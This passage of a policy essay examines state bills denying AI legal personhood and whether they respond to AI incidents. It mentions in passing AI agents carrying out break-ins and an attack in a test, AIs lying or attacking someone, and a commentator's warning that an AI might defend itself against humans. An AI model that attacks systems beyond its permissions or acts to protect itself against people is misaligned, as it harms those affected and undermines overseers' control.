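Kentucky's proposal is a better test of whether the incidents changed the argument about personhood, because it came two months after the break-in. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, wants the state to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability. In LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, she cited roughly 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 about crimes involving AI. The report put the losses at more than $893 million. She was mainly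 concerned about people who commit fraud and then blame a machine, much as Maynard was concerned about companies in Oklahoma.

Denying AI personhood doesn't ensure that a developer will pay for harm, though. Ohio lawmakers also introduced a bill that would fine developers up to $50,000 per violation if their models encouraged self-harm or violence. When Claggett's committee discussed AI bills late in 2026, he said of the problem, "It's not the developers". News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that he considered none of the bills ready for a vote, including the one that would prevent AI marriage. A sponsor of the bill to fine developers blamed tech companies' money for the delay.

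Federal pressure can also weaken a bill. In Missouri, Joe Nicola proposed a bill that would deny AI personhood and make its owners or operators responsible for the harm it causes. The White House told him that the bill was too broad and some of its penalties too steep. By April 2026 he was writing an eleventh version and was willing to soften it for developers (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The final text of a law is therefore a poor guide to how angry people were and whom they were angry at.

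### Whether the backlash is against AI itself

Some measures apply to every AI system, whoever made it, which is the best evidence that people are turning against AI systems as such. The state bans make no exception for a well-behaved AI or a responsible company, and Sanders and Casar would prohibit superintelligence even if its developer had a perfect safety record. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* describes a coalition of labor unions, faith groups and AI researchers that demanded "No AI Personhood" in its Pro-Human AI Declaration in early 2026. This broad opposition is consistent with the spillover in the Ezal experiment.

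But legislators can ban a technology without blaming it, as many countries have done with asbestos. The sponsors' explanations suggest that most of them see AI similarly, as something people make and could use to avoid responsibility. None of the six sponsors in the table is known to have argued that AIs should be denied rights because an AI had lied or attacked someone. The Tennessee press release comes closest, but it lists the deaths alongside AIs acting as chief executives and running for office, which had not necessarily harmed anyone.

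The timing is also hard to explain as a backlash against misconduct. Idaho passed its law months before ChatGPT was released, and five of the six proposals in the table predate the Hugging Face attack. Some of the strongest local opposition is to data centres. States had enacted 28 laws on data centres by mid-2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), and several protect residents from higher electricity bills.

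Harm by AI agents has led some scholars to propose a form of legal status for them. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that the hardest legal question after such harm will be which AI caused it. The Hugging Face attack illustrates this problem, since only some of the agents in the test took part. Their proposed "Algorithmic Corporation" would make agents identifiable and accountable. Like the European Parliament's electronic persons, it doesn't require anyone to care about an AI's welfare.

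The state laws could outlast both the incidents and the current generation of AI. The Regulatory Review objects that none of them expires or requires a review if the science of consciousness changes, and proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary law, so the Review's claim that these laws close the question permanently is too strong. But repeal needs a majority willing to vote for something that sounds like rights for robots, while an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the ban even if nobody wanted to raise the subject.

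Companies can give AI some protection without a change in the law. In October 2026, less than three months after disclosing its models' break-ins, Anthropic was preparing to prohibit users from subjecting Claude to sustained and needless cruelty. McCarthy, in *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?*, called the rule an affront to human dignity and warned that an AI trained to act as if it were conscious might defend itself against humans. He didn't mention the break-ins. He objected to the word "cruelty", but not to a ban on "abuse" of the company's product. Survey respondents were similarly more willing to protect machines from cruelty when the survey statement didn't call this a right.
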